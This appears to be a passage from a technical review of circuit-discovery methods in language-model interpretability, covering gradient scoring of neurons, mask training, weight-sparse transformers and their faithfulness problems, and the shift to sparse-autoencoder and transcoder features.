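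Exact patching on the same prompts can't solve this problem. It identifies neurons that the linear approximation overrated, but a neuron that happens to matter on those 300 pairs will pass too, so new prompts are necessary. Even on new prompts, testing the faithfulness of the whole circuit is a weak check. Irrelevant neurons hardly lower the score, so an analyst could still spend most of the time labelling them.

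The highest real scores are easier to separate than those in this example. Arora and colleagues found that scores for MLP neurons were more spread out and had more outliers than scores for coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream. But the scores soon flatten out. In their circuit for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron at "cars" scored 0.52, the tenth about 0.20 and the thirtieth just under 0.09. Near the cutoff for a 500-neuron circuit, small errors probably determine which neurons are included.

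The method of averaging also affects which neurons are selected. Arora and colleagues average signed scores, so a neuron that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half gets a score near zero. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values, which keeps such a neuron on the list. But chance effects then no longer cancel, so an irrelevant neuron keeps a positive score no matter how many prompts the researcher adds. Both averages give a low score to a neuron that matters on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues found some nodes like this, such as ones that responded only to a particular name.

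For a single prompt, Arora and colleagues keep every neuron whose score is at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits, instead of keeping a fixed number of neurons. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this left 257 neurons.

### Edges between neurons

Gradients make edges cheaper as well, but not cheap enough to score them all. When a neuron's activation changes by Δa, it adds Δa times its output direction to the residual stream, and a later neuron reads the stream through its input directions. The score of the edge is therefore

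edge score = Δa · (output direction · input direction) · (slope of m at the later neuron's input)

A gated neuron has two input directions, so it needs two such terms. If the normalisation divisor is constant, the dot product in the middle is the same for every token and prompt. Kramár and colleagues point out that one could compute these products once and reuse them. For Llama-3.1-8B, storing 100 billion products at two bytes each would take about 200 gigabytes, or 400 with both input directions, compared with about 16 for the model itself. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find only the largest scores.

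The later neuron can also be on a flat part of its nonlinearity, in which case the slope again misses the effect. Kramár and colleagues propose estimating the change in the later neuron's input and then recomputing its activation exactly, which adds almost no compute for neurons.

Arora and colleagues avoid most of the computation by choosing nodes first. They rank the neurons by their individual scores, keep the top 1,000, and score only the edges among those. A thousand nodes have at most about 500,000 edges (1,000 × 999 / 2), roughly 200,000 times fewer than the full graph. They then keep the edges with the largest scores and drop any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

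They also have to decide what counts as an edge. Suppose neuron A contributes 0.3 to neuron C directly and 0.5 through neuron B. An ordinary gradient gives the edge from A to C a score of 0.8, although the 0.5 also appears in the edges from A to B and from B to C. Blocking the gradient through the MLPs between A and C leaves 0.3 and removes the double counting. In their tests, RelP with this blocking chose better edges than either RelP without it or integrated gradients, though the circuit still needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

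Choosing nodes before scoring edges can exclude a neuron whose effects largely cancel. A neuron with a direct effect of +2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8 has a total effect of only 0.2, so it might not make the top 1,000 even if every score were exact. Scoring its edges would reveal two large influences in opposite directions.

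## What happens when a mask is trained over single neurons?

Gradient methods score each neuron separately, but a circuit is a set of neurons, and the best set may not be the neurons with the highest individual scores. There are too many sets to test them all, since even a model with 1,300 neurons has about 118 billion sets of four. Researchers can instead give every neuron a switch and use gradient descent to adjust all the switches together while the model's weights stay fixed. The collection of switches is called a mask.

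### One switch per neuron

Let a_i be the normal activation of neuron i, ã_i its ablated value, and q_i its switch. During the search, the neuron's activation is

masked activation = q_i · a_i + (1 − q_i) · ã_i

At q_i = 1 the neuron works normally. At q_i = 0 it takes the ablated value, which may be zero, an average, or the value from the counterfactual prompt. Training the switches minimises

loss = task loss + λ Σ q_i

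The task loss is low when the masked model gives the right answer, and λ is the price of keeping one neuron.

A real switch has only two positions, so there is no slope for gradient descent to follow. The usual solution is to let the switches take values between 0 and 1 during training. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues do this with a random formula called the Hard Concrete distribution, in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025). Each switch has one trainable number, log α_i. At each training step, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

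s_i = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α_i) / 0.66 )

q_i = min(1, max(0, 1.2 s_i − 0.1))

The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. The second line stretches that range slightly at both ends and clips the result back to between 0 and 1, so a switch is often exactly 0 or 1. With log α_i = 0, for example, it is 0 on 17% of draws and 1 on another 17%. The gradient can flow through the remaining draws. The penalty adds up each switch's probability of being above 0, and after training Haider and colleagues keep every neuron for which this probability exceeds one half.

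### A three-neuron example

Suppose three neurons affect the choice between "are" and "is", and their effects add up. Neuron A raises the logit difference m by 2.0, B by 1.5 and C by 0.1, and m is 0 when all three are ablated. The task loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and each neuron the mask keeps adds a penalty of 0.05.

| Neurons kept | Logit difference | Task loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
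| None | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.05 | 0.177 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.05 | 0.251 |
| A and B | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.130 |
| A, B and C | 3.6 | 0.027 | 0.15 | 0.177 |

The best circuit is A and B. With every switch starting at 0.5 and no random draws, opening A's switch initially lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.284, B's at 0.213 and C's at 0.014. Only C's rate is below the penalty of 0.05, so training opens A and B and closes C. A ends at 1 and C at 0. B stops at about 0.91 because opening it further would lower the task loss by less than the added penalty. Rounding B to 1 then gives the best circuit.

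The price determines the size of the circuit. At 0.2 per neuron, A alone would have the lowest total.

Rounding one mask value from 0.91 to 1 does little harm, but rounding thousands of values near 0.5 could change the model's output considerably. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits how often mask values fall between 0 and 1.

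### Five units out of 1,300

De Cao and colleagues studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 hidden units. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward. They looked for the units they had to change to reverse the model's choice of verb, so their switches work the opposite way. A switch at 1 replaces the unit's activation with a learned value, and one at 0 leaves the unit alone.

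The switches were trained on 11,000 artificial sentences for subject-verb agreement and tested on 1,000 more. A second task used sentences about people with various occupations, where the model had to choose "he" or "she". Changing five units of the hidden state only at the subject reversed the verb in 88.8% of sentences, and changing an average of 5.7 units there reversed the pronoun in 95.8%. Changing units at every word before the prediction reversed 99.3% of verbs and all the pronouns, with an average of 3.3 units for each task.

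De Cao and colleagues conclude that these units play no other discernible role. Their evidence is an extra loss term, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention at every word. But they computed it on the same artificial sentences, which use only 20 subject and object nouns and 15 verbs. The term would not detect a unit's additional role in tracking open quotation marks, for example, unless some of those sentences contained quotations.

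They also argue that the extra term hardly mattered, which would suggest that the model has specialised units for these tasks. Their results for agreement don't fully support this. When they intervened at every word, the extra term reduced the average divergence, a measure of how much the intervention disturbed the model's other predictions, from 0.208 to 0.075, with the same number of units and almost the same accuracy.

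The selected units also varied. Over 25 runs with interventions at every word, training always selected units 79, 498 and 776, but selected three others in only 32% to 56% of runs. Lakretz and colleagues had already identified two of these six units, 776 and 988, in 2019 by ablating units one at a time. Training never selected 776 or 988 when it intervened only at the subject. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units selected at the subject start the memory of its grammatical number and that other units then store it.

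To make the verb singular, training pushed the value of unit 776 to −1.00, the lowest an LSTM unit can take. This shows that an extreme value of the unit can change the verb, but not that the unit normally determines it. The experiments are good evidence that a few units can control these predictions in these sentences, but weak evidence that those units do nothing else.

### How many neurons does a selected block need?

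Haider and colleagues masked GPT-2 small at several levels at once, using 55,465 switches for attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads, MLP neurons, and coordinates of the attention and MLP vectors. Turning off a block's switch ablates everything inside it, and ablated units take their values from the counterfactual prompt. The loss penalises circuit size, differences from the full model's predictions, and any prompt where the right answer's logit doesn't exceed the wrong answer's by a set margin.

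Training the masks used 150 to 200 prompts per task. The tasks were the indirect object task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a year with a later year. The search kept only some of the 12 MLP blocks and only some of the neurons inside them.

| Task | MLP blocks kept | Neurons in those blocks | Neurons kept | Share removed | Accuracy on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
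| Indirect object | 6 | 18,432 | 9,735 | 47% | 95.8% |
| Pronoun for a name | 3 | 9,216 | 3,291 | 64% | 98.4% |
| Later year | 6 | 18,432 | 3,366 | 82% | 99.2% |

So between about half and four-fifths of the neurons in the selected blocks were unnecessary. Two methods that search for edges between heads and blocks kept all 12 MLP blocks on every task, and therefore every MLP neuron. Masking single weights did not help much to remove neurons either. With the method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), a neuron drops out only if the mask removes every weight leading into it, and no MLP neuron met this condition on the indirect object task.

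"Unnecessary" has a narrow meaning here, because counterfactual ablation does not test neurons that only handle what the two prompts share. Even so, more than 3,000 neurons remain on each task, far too many for a person to examine one by one.

The indirect object circuit may also prefer the right name more strongly than the full model does. Its average logit difference was 5.0, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for all of GPT-2 small on their own version of the task. The margin term rewards a clear preference for the right name, whether or not the full model has one.

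Haider and colleagues chose counterfactual values because they thought zero or mean ablation might lead training to a new solution instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. They repeated the search on Llama-3.2-1B from five different starting points and found very similar circuits. The result therefore doesn't depend on the starting point, but all five runs could still have reached the same wrong answer.

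### Training models with few connections

A mask over an ordinary model tends to keep thousands of neurons, perhaps because the model spreads each behaviour over many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models with sparse weights, setting all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every update. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

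Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels. This gives the stream a privileged basis, because rotating it would make the sparse weight matrices dense.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quote. The mask had a switch for every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel (a coordinate of a head's query, key or value vectors), and every place where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. An edge was a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

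Their switches are always fully on or off. Each node has a trained number and is on when that number is above zero. The program replaces this step with a smooth curve only when computing gradients. Nodes outside the circuit take their average value over the training text. After training the mask, the researchers searched for the number of nodes that just reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

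In a comparison of sparse and dense models that predicted ordinary code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at the same task loss. Training masks also gave much smaller circuits than choosing nodes by gradient scores. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance on the tasks.

Some of these circuits are small enough to draw in full. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing quote.

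The most convincing evidence that a circuit describes the intact model comes from a task about nested lists, in which the model must decide whether to close one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A description that fitted only the pruned circuit would probably not have predicted an error in the whole model.

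Some nodes don't have a single meaning, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where a concept is sometimes still spread over several nodes that also do other things. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests whether individual weights are understandable across all the training text rather than on single tasks.

Sparse weights also make models much less efficient. With the total number of weights fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and do not expect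 them ever to be as efficient.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside that the team accepted in return for clean circuits. To explain an existing model, the team tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. In two examples, they changed one node of the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model, whose prediction then shifted in the expected direction. They call these results preliminary.

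### Four reasons to doubt the small circuits

In February 2026, jacob_drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reported a replication carried out in Anthropic's fellows programme. He trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, a simplified indirect object task
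- ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop

The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the two pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but jacob_drori found four signs that they did not show how the intact models worked.

He first changed the "he" or "she" task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model would have learned this rule from ordinary stories, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size did distinguish the two tasks. But a researcher who had only the 30-node circuit might have mistaken it for a real mechanism.

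Another circuit lacked an important attention pattern. One head attended strongly from the last word to the name in the full model, but equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit still worked because the mask had kept only value channels that were strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so the average over all the words mostly contained information about the name.

Some nodes also changed meaning between the pruned and full models. In one circuit, a node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. Another seemed to separate questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict the sentence type. Labels given to these nodes from the pruned circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

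The last problem was that many circuits failed on new prompts. The training prompts for the "him" or "her" task always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by finding the gender of the first name or by a shortcut, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs from different starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, as the shortcut would.

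This last result is the most serious because the circuits were small, readable and accurate on the prompts used to find them, yet implemented the wrong rule. It also shows that a different starting point can lead to a different explanation, which did not happen in Haider and colleagues' five runs.

One important difference from the original is that jacob_drori replaced ablated activations with zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. He suspects that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed around 100 more nodes. He criticizes only the pruning method, not the training of sparse models. His results don't refute the circuit for nested lists, which correctly predicted errors in the full model, but they mean that other circuits need a similar test.

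### How pruning can create a new mechanism

Masking a network is a way of training it. Researchers have shown that choosing which parts of a network with random, untrained weights to keep can give good performance on image tasks, so the solution comes from the mask. In a trained language model, the mask can likewise add information about the task instead of only revealing what the model already does.

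A search over single neurons can easily find a mask that fits a few hundred prompts by chance, because there are so many possible masks. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and the "he" or "she" task used only ten different names. A search over neurons has hundreds of times as many units as a search over heads, so it has far more freedom to fit the prompts. Gao and colleagues also tuned the settings of their pruning procedure over 256 runs for each model and task, which made it more likely that they would find a circuit that fit by chance.

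Mask training can find a false circuit when some neurons normally cancel each other. Suppose neuron A raises the logit difference by 2.0, B raises it by 4.0 and C lowers it by 4.0. The full model's logit difference is 2.0, and removing B and C together leaves it unchanged, so A is responsible for the answer. With the same task loss and penalty as in the earlier example, keeping only A gives a total loss of 0.177. Keeping only B gives 0.068, because C no longer cancels its effect. Training would therefore keep B and discard A.

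Removing the circuit from the full model would not expose the mistake, because the logit difference falls from 2.0 to −2.0 without B, which makes B look essential. Comparing the circuit with the full model would help here, because B alone gives 4.0 instead of 2.0. But if B and C had effects of +2.0 and −2.0, B alone would match the full model.

The normalisation step before the output can also make a pruned circuit favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose the final residual stream has length 100 in the full model, with a component of 5 in the direction that favours the right answer. Dividing by the length gives 0.05. If pruning shrinks the stream to a length of 10 and leaves only 1 of those 5 units, the result is 0.1, so the circuit favours the answer twice as strongly with a fifth of the signal. When jacob_drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model,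 the circuits became much larger. On the same-gender prompts they generalised better in his larger model but worse in his smaller one, so normalisation can't be the only cause of poor generalisation.

Gao and colleagues argued that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because putting a model into unnatural states should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but training a mask searches for the rare combinations that help, so the argument is much weaker for the circuits that pruning returns. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that their circuits fell short of a stricter standard, under which each omitted node takes values drawn at random from ordinary text instead of its average.

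A commenter on the replication, who had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of graph, proposed ablating random or deliberately harmful subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. In the cancelling example, B alone would fail this test, because its logit difference would vary between 0 and 6.0 depending on whether A and C were on. But A alone would also fail, since switching C on without B gives −2.0. Only a circuit with all three neurons would pass, even though B and C together contribute nothing. Stricter tests like this would probably make many circuits more faithful but also larger.

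## Why did circuit research move from neurons to learned features?

By 2023, researchers could estimate the effect of every neuron in a language model with a few passes through the model, but they could describe few of the neurons with the largest effects. Over the next two years, much of the field switched from building circuits out of neurons to building them out of learned features. By late 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) had published *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding, displaying and checking circuits of features.

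The argument for the change has five steps:

1. A circuit explains a behaviour only if someone can describe what its units do.
2. Single neurons often have no good description.
3. Superposition is the cause. The model's real units are directions in activation space, and there are more of them than neurons.
4. Dictionary learning, for example training an SAE, recovers those directions.
5. Circuits should therefore consist of learned features.

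The opening step sets a standard for explanations, so no experiment can confirm or refute it. Someone who only wants to know which parts of a model to edit might not need that standard. The claims about neurons, superposition and dictionaries are empirical. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that the features match the model's own activations closely enough for a finding about one to hold for the other.

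A weaker argument for features is that they could be better circuit nodes than neurons even if they are only a convenient description of the model, provided people can interpret them and they account for the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only convenient. Some objections to dictionaries refute the claim that they recover the model's real units but don't refute this weaker argument.

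If Cammarata's recount of GPT-2 XL's neurons is right, the claim that neurons can't be adequately described is much weaker than it seemed in 2023. But his standard was looser than OpenAI's, so the comparison between neurons and features matters more than any count of readable neurons.

### Are learned features easier to describe?

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on small Pythia models and scored the features with OpenAI's simulation method. They compared 150 features from the residual stream with 150 units from each of four alternatives: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

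The learned features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they did about as well as ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that late features are harder for a language model to describe because they are often better explained by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

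Even the better scores were not high. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring feature as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns, which sounds polysemantic. A score of 0.57 means the description accounted for about a third of the variance in the feature's activation.

The main comparison also provides little evidence about MLP neurons, because its baseline is the coordinates of the residual stream. The residual stream has almost no privileged basis, so most methods of choosing directions should outperform its coordinates.

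Bricken and colleagues came closer to a fair test because they trained their dictionaries on the activations of MLP neurons. One member of the team rated 162 units, a mix of features and neurons, according to Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026). The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons, but this result comes from one rater and a one-layer model.

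Marks and colleagues used more raters, asking crowdworkers to judge features and neurons from Pythia-70M, some chosen at random and some from circuits. The crowdworkers rated features significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from circuits more interpretable than random features. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues relied on a published evaluation that compared its SAEs with other SAEs, not with neurons.

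The largest human study, by Colin and colleagues, collected 16,835 responses from 481 people on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant judged either neurons or dictionary elements. In each trial, they saw nine images that strongly activated one unit and nine for contrast, then chose which of two new images belonged with the activating ones. Guessing would be right half the time, and a unit that responds to several unrelated patterns should make the choice harder.

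The dictionary elements came from non-negative matrix factorisation, a simpler method than an SAE. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, split the layer's activations on those images into ten non-negative elements, and kept the element that was most often the strongest. In all three experiments, people did better with the dictionary elements than with the neurons, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

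This is good evidence that people recognise one pattern more easily than a mixture. But the comparison favours the dictionary, because participants saw only the most common of the ten elements that replaced each neuron. If a neuron responded to three patterns, a full description would still need the other two. The result is also about visual patterns in convolutional networks, and it may not carry over to language models, whose units can respond to grammar or abstract topics.

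### Does superposition explain the difference?

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each dictionary element lines up with a single neuron. For an element d in a layer of p neurons,

alignment = (√p − Σ|d_i| / √(Σ d_i²)) / (√p − 1)

With four neurons, a dictionary element has an alignment of 1 if it uses one neuron, 0.59 if it uses two equally, and 0 if it uses all four equally. The elements from ResNet50 were less aligned with neurons than those from VGG16. People found ResNet50 more interpretable than VGG16 only when they judged dictionary elements.

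Low alignment means patterns are spread over several neurons, which can happen without superposition. A dictionary of ten elements also can't show that a layer has more features than neurons. The published abstract describes ResNet50's representations only as "potentially more superposed".

Standard ICA finds at most one direction per dimension, so it can undo a rotation but, unlike an SAE, can't separate more features than the space has dimensions. If superposition were the main reason that single coordinates are hard to read, SAE features should be clearly easier to describe than ICA directions. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiment, SAE features were clearly easier to describe in the early layers but not in layer 4. Poor descriptions of late features might hide a real advantage in layer 4, so the result there neither refutes nor supports superposition.

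Bricken and colleagues themselves showed that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so the claim that superposition causes polysemanticity is the least secure of the empirical steps. The weaker version of the argument doesn't need this claim, because people may find features easier to interpret than neurons whatever the cause of polysemanticity.

### Smaller circuits for subject-verb agreement

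Readable units would be of little use if a circuit needed thousands of them. The main evidence that circuits don't need that many came from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, released in 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025. Marks and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on four versions of the agreement task. For Pythia they trained 19 SAEs, one for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and three for each of the six layers (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). For Gemma they used public SAEs.

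One circuit search scored every sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature and error term with integrated gradients and kept those above a threshold. Its neuron baseline applied the same method to the coordinates of the model's vectors.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 feature nodes and 50,000 neurons. Removing a few of the feature circuit's nodes from the full model eliminated its performance on the task, but doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

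These ratios of 15 and 100 overstate the advantage of feature circuits. The neuron baseline doesn't use MLP neurons, for which Arora and colleagues later found much smaller circuits. The feature circuits also include error nodes, each of which carries a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these can't fairly be compared with neurons, so they also tested circuits without them. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

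The remaining reason is that a larger dictionary makes small circuits easier to find. The Pythia SAEs have 64 features for every coordinate. If a dictionary had a separate entry for every vector the model ever produces, each layer would need only one node per token, and the circuit would be tiny but explain nothing. Marks and colleagues guarded against this by testing their circuits on new pairs of prompts and having people rate the features, but a small number of nodes is weak evidence on its own.

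In their case study, Marks and colleagues used readable features to explain how models match verbs to subjects in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention then carries the subject's number to the position before the verb. In both Pythia and Gemma, the circuit for this structure shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". This account would have been very hard to write from a list of coordinates. But to keep the number of nodes manageable, the study describes circuits with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

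They also grouped text automatically into thousands of narrow behaviours in Pythia-70M and found a circuit for each. One group contained sequences that increase by one, such as "Step 3" followed by "Step 4". In that group's circuit, the model combines a feature that copies the earlier number with another that moves to the next item.

### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues tested whether features are useful for more than explanation. They trained a classifier on the internal activations of each model to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's profession only 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4%.

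They then found the classifier's circuit, read the text that activated each feature, and judged which features were unrelated to the profession. They rejected 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. They set the rejected features to zero and, in one version, also retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They call the procedure SHIFT.

They could not do the same with neurons, because they found essentially none of them interpretable. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick the 55 or 43 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablated those. This gave the neuron method an unfair advantage, since SHIFT never uses balanced data. The table shows how often each classifier identified the profession, overall and for the group it handled worst, such as male nurses.

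| Method | Pythia-70M, overall | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, overall | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen by people (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

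Marks and colleagues argue that neurons gave a poor result because the ones that mattered most for gender also helped to identify the profession, so ablating them damaged both. One would expect this of units that mix several meanings.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task was too easy to show that SAEs are needed. Ablating only the ten rejected features at Pythia's embeddings gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from ablating all 55. These ten features depend on little more than the current word. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased training data, without using an SAE, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining.

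The features succeeded on this task largely by picking out gendered words. The post doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and it notes that later studies had promising results on more complex data. The word list's success doesn't support the neuron baseline either, since a word list uses no internal units. A better test would use a cue that a word list can't capture, and the post suggests separating correct answers from answers that merely flatter the user.

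### Following a computation through an MLP

SAE features are hard to connect across an MLP because a feature in the MLP's input can affect a feature in its output through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Gradients measure the connection only for the current prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the example of an input feature for Polish surnames that activates some output feature on one prompt. We can't tell from that gradient whether Polish surnames always activate the output feature, or whether English surnames would too.

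Transcoders avoid this problem. Their training loss is the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, plus a penalty on total activation. When feature i in one layer writes to the residual stream and feature j in a later layer reads from it, the direct contribution at the same token is

contribution = z_i · (d_i · e_j)

Here z_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is the direction it writes, and e_j is the direction feature j reads. Only z_i depends on the prompt. If d_i · e_j is 0.4, feature i always adds 0.4 to the input of feature j for each unit of its activation.

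Researchers can use the same fixed weights to infer what a feature detects without any sample text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda multiplied one GPT-2 small feature's reading direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" scored highest, which suggests that the feature detects mainly Polish surnames.

MLP neurons also read and write in fixed directions, so this property gives transcoders an advantage over SAEs but not over neurons. The case for preferring transcoders to neurons rests on their features being easier to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda rated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference that could easily be chance. The test included no neurons, so it supports replacing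 SAEs with transcoders but provides no direct evidence about how transcoders compare with neurons.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Reconstruction errors are a problem for the claim that dictionaries recover the model's real units. In Pythia-70M, replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction at a single layer raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. A rise of 0.58 means the model gives the correct next token, on average, about 56% as much probability as before.

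The same results look much better as a percentage. Marks and colleagues report that the SAEs recover 92% to 97% of the loss, but the worst case on this scale is setting the whole vector to zero. That would raise the loss by roughly 7 to 12, so even a substantial rise from using the SAEs looks small by comparison.

A small reconstruction error can also contain the information a task depends on. Suppose a vector is (10, 1) and the next layer uses only its second coordinate. An SAE that reconstructs the vector as (10, 0) misses about 1% of its squared length but all of the information the next layer uses.

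Marks and colleagues reply that keeping the errors as nodes at least makes visible what the SAE fails to capture. They also noticed that better SAEs left a smaller share of the effect to error nodes, so that share could measure an SAE's quality. But error nodes still don't meet the argument's original standard, because an analyst can't describe them at all, whereas a polysemantic neuron at least has a list of things that activate it.

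Some learned features are also hard to interpret. The Gemma dictionaries include features that are active mainly on the special token at the start of a text. These features can strongly affect the output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and left them out of the SHIFT experiment.

### One concept, many features

Dictionaries can also divide a concept more finely than an analyst wants, an effect called feature splitting. Cunningham and colleagues found separate features for apostrophes before "s", in words like "we'll", and in words like "don't". This split may be useful, since each kind of apostrophe predicts a different next token. Splitting is less helpful in Marks and colleagues' circuit for sequences, which contains separate copying features for separate numbers where an analyst would probably want just one.

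The sparsity penalty can also cause feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a model represents "parents" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for plural nouns and one for family members. A dictionary with a feature for each direction needs a total activation of 2 to reconstruct the vector. A single "parents" feature, halfway between them, needs only 1.41. Training therefore favours the "parents" feature, and the plural feature does not activate on "parents" even though the model uses the plural direction there.

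In a circuit search, the label "plural nouns" would be wrong for an unpredictable set of nouns. If many nouns have their own features, each feature will matter on only a few prompts, so its average score may fall below the cutoff. The circuit would then omit the model's representation of grammatical number, even though the model uses the same direction for every noun.

The researcher also chooses the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with from 512 to 131,072 features for the same 512 neurons. The dictionary's random starting weights can affect the result too, so two researchers who study the same model on the same prompts may get circuits with different nodes. Neurons don't have this problem, because everyone who studies a model has the same ones. Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorisation over SAEs partly because SAE results are sensitive to training settings.

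Bricken and colleagues' best reply is that they found similar features in different models. This suggests that some features reflect more than one training run, but it doesn't show that most features in a dictionary do. They also preferred SAEs to stronger dictionary learning methods because a stronger method might extract features that the model itself can't access, while an SAE has much the same form as an MLP layer and so should be about as powerful. This makes SAE features more plausible as units of the model, but it doesn't suggest they are the only possible set.

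### Features from a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In one version, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each trained matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and redrew everything else. They also used the models before any training.

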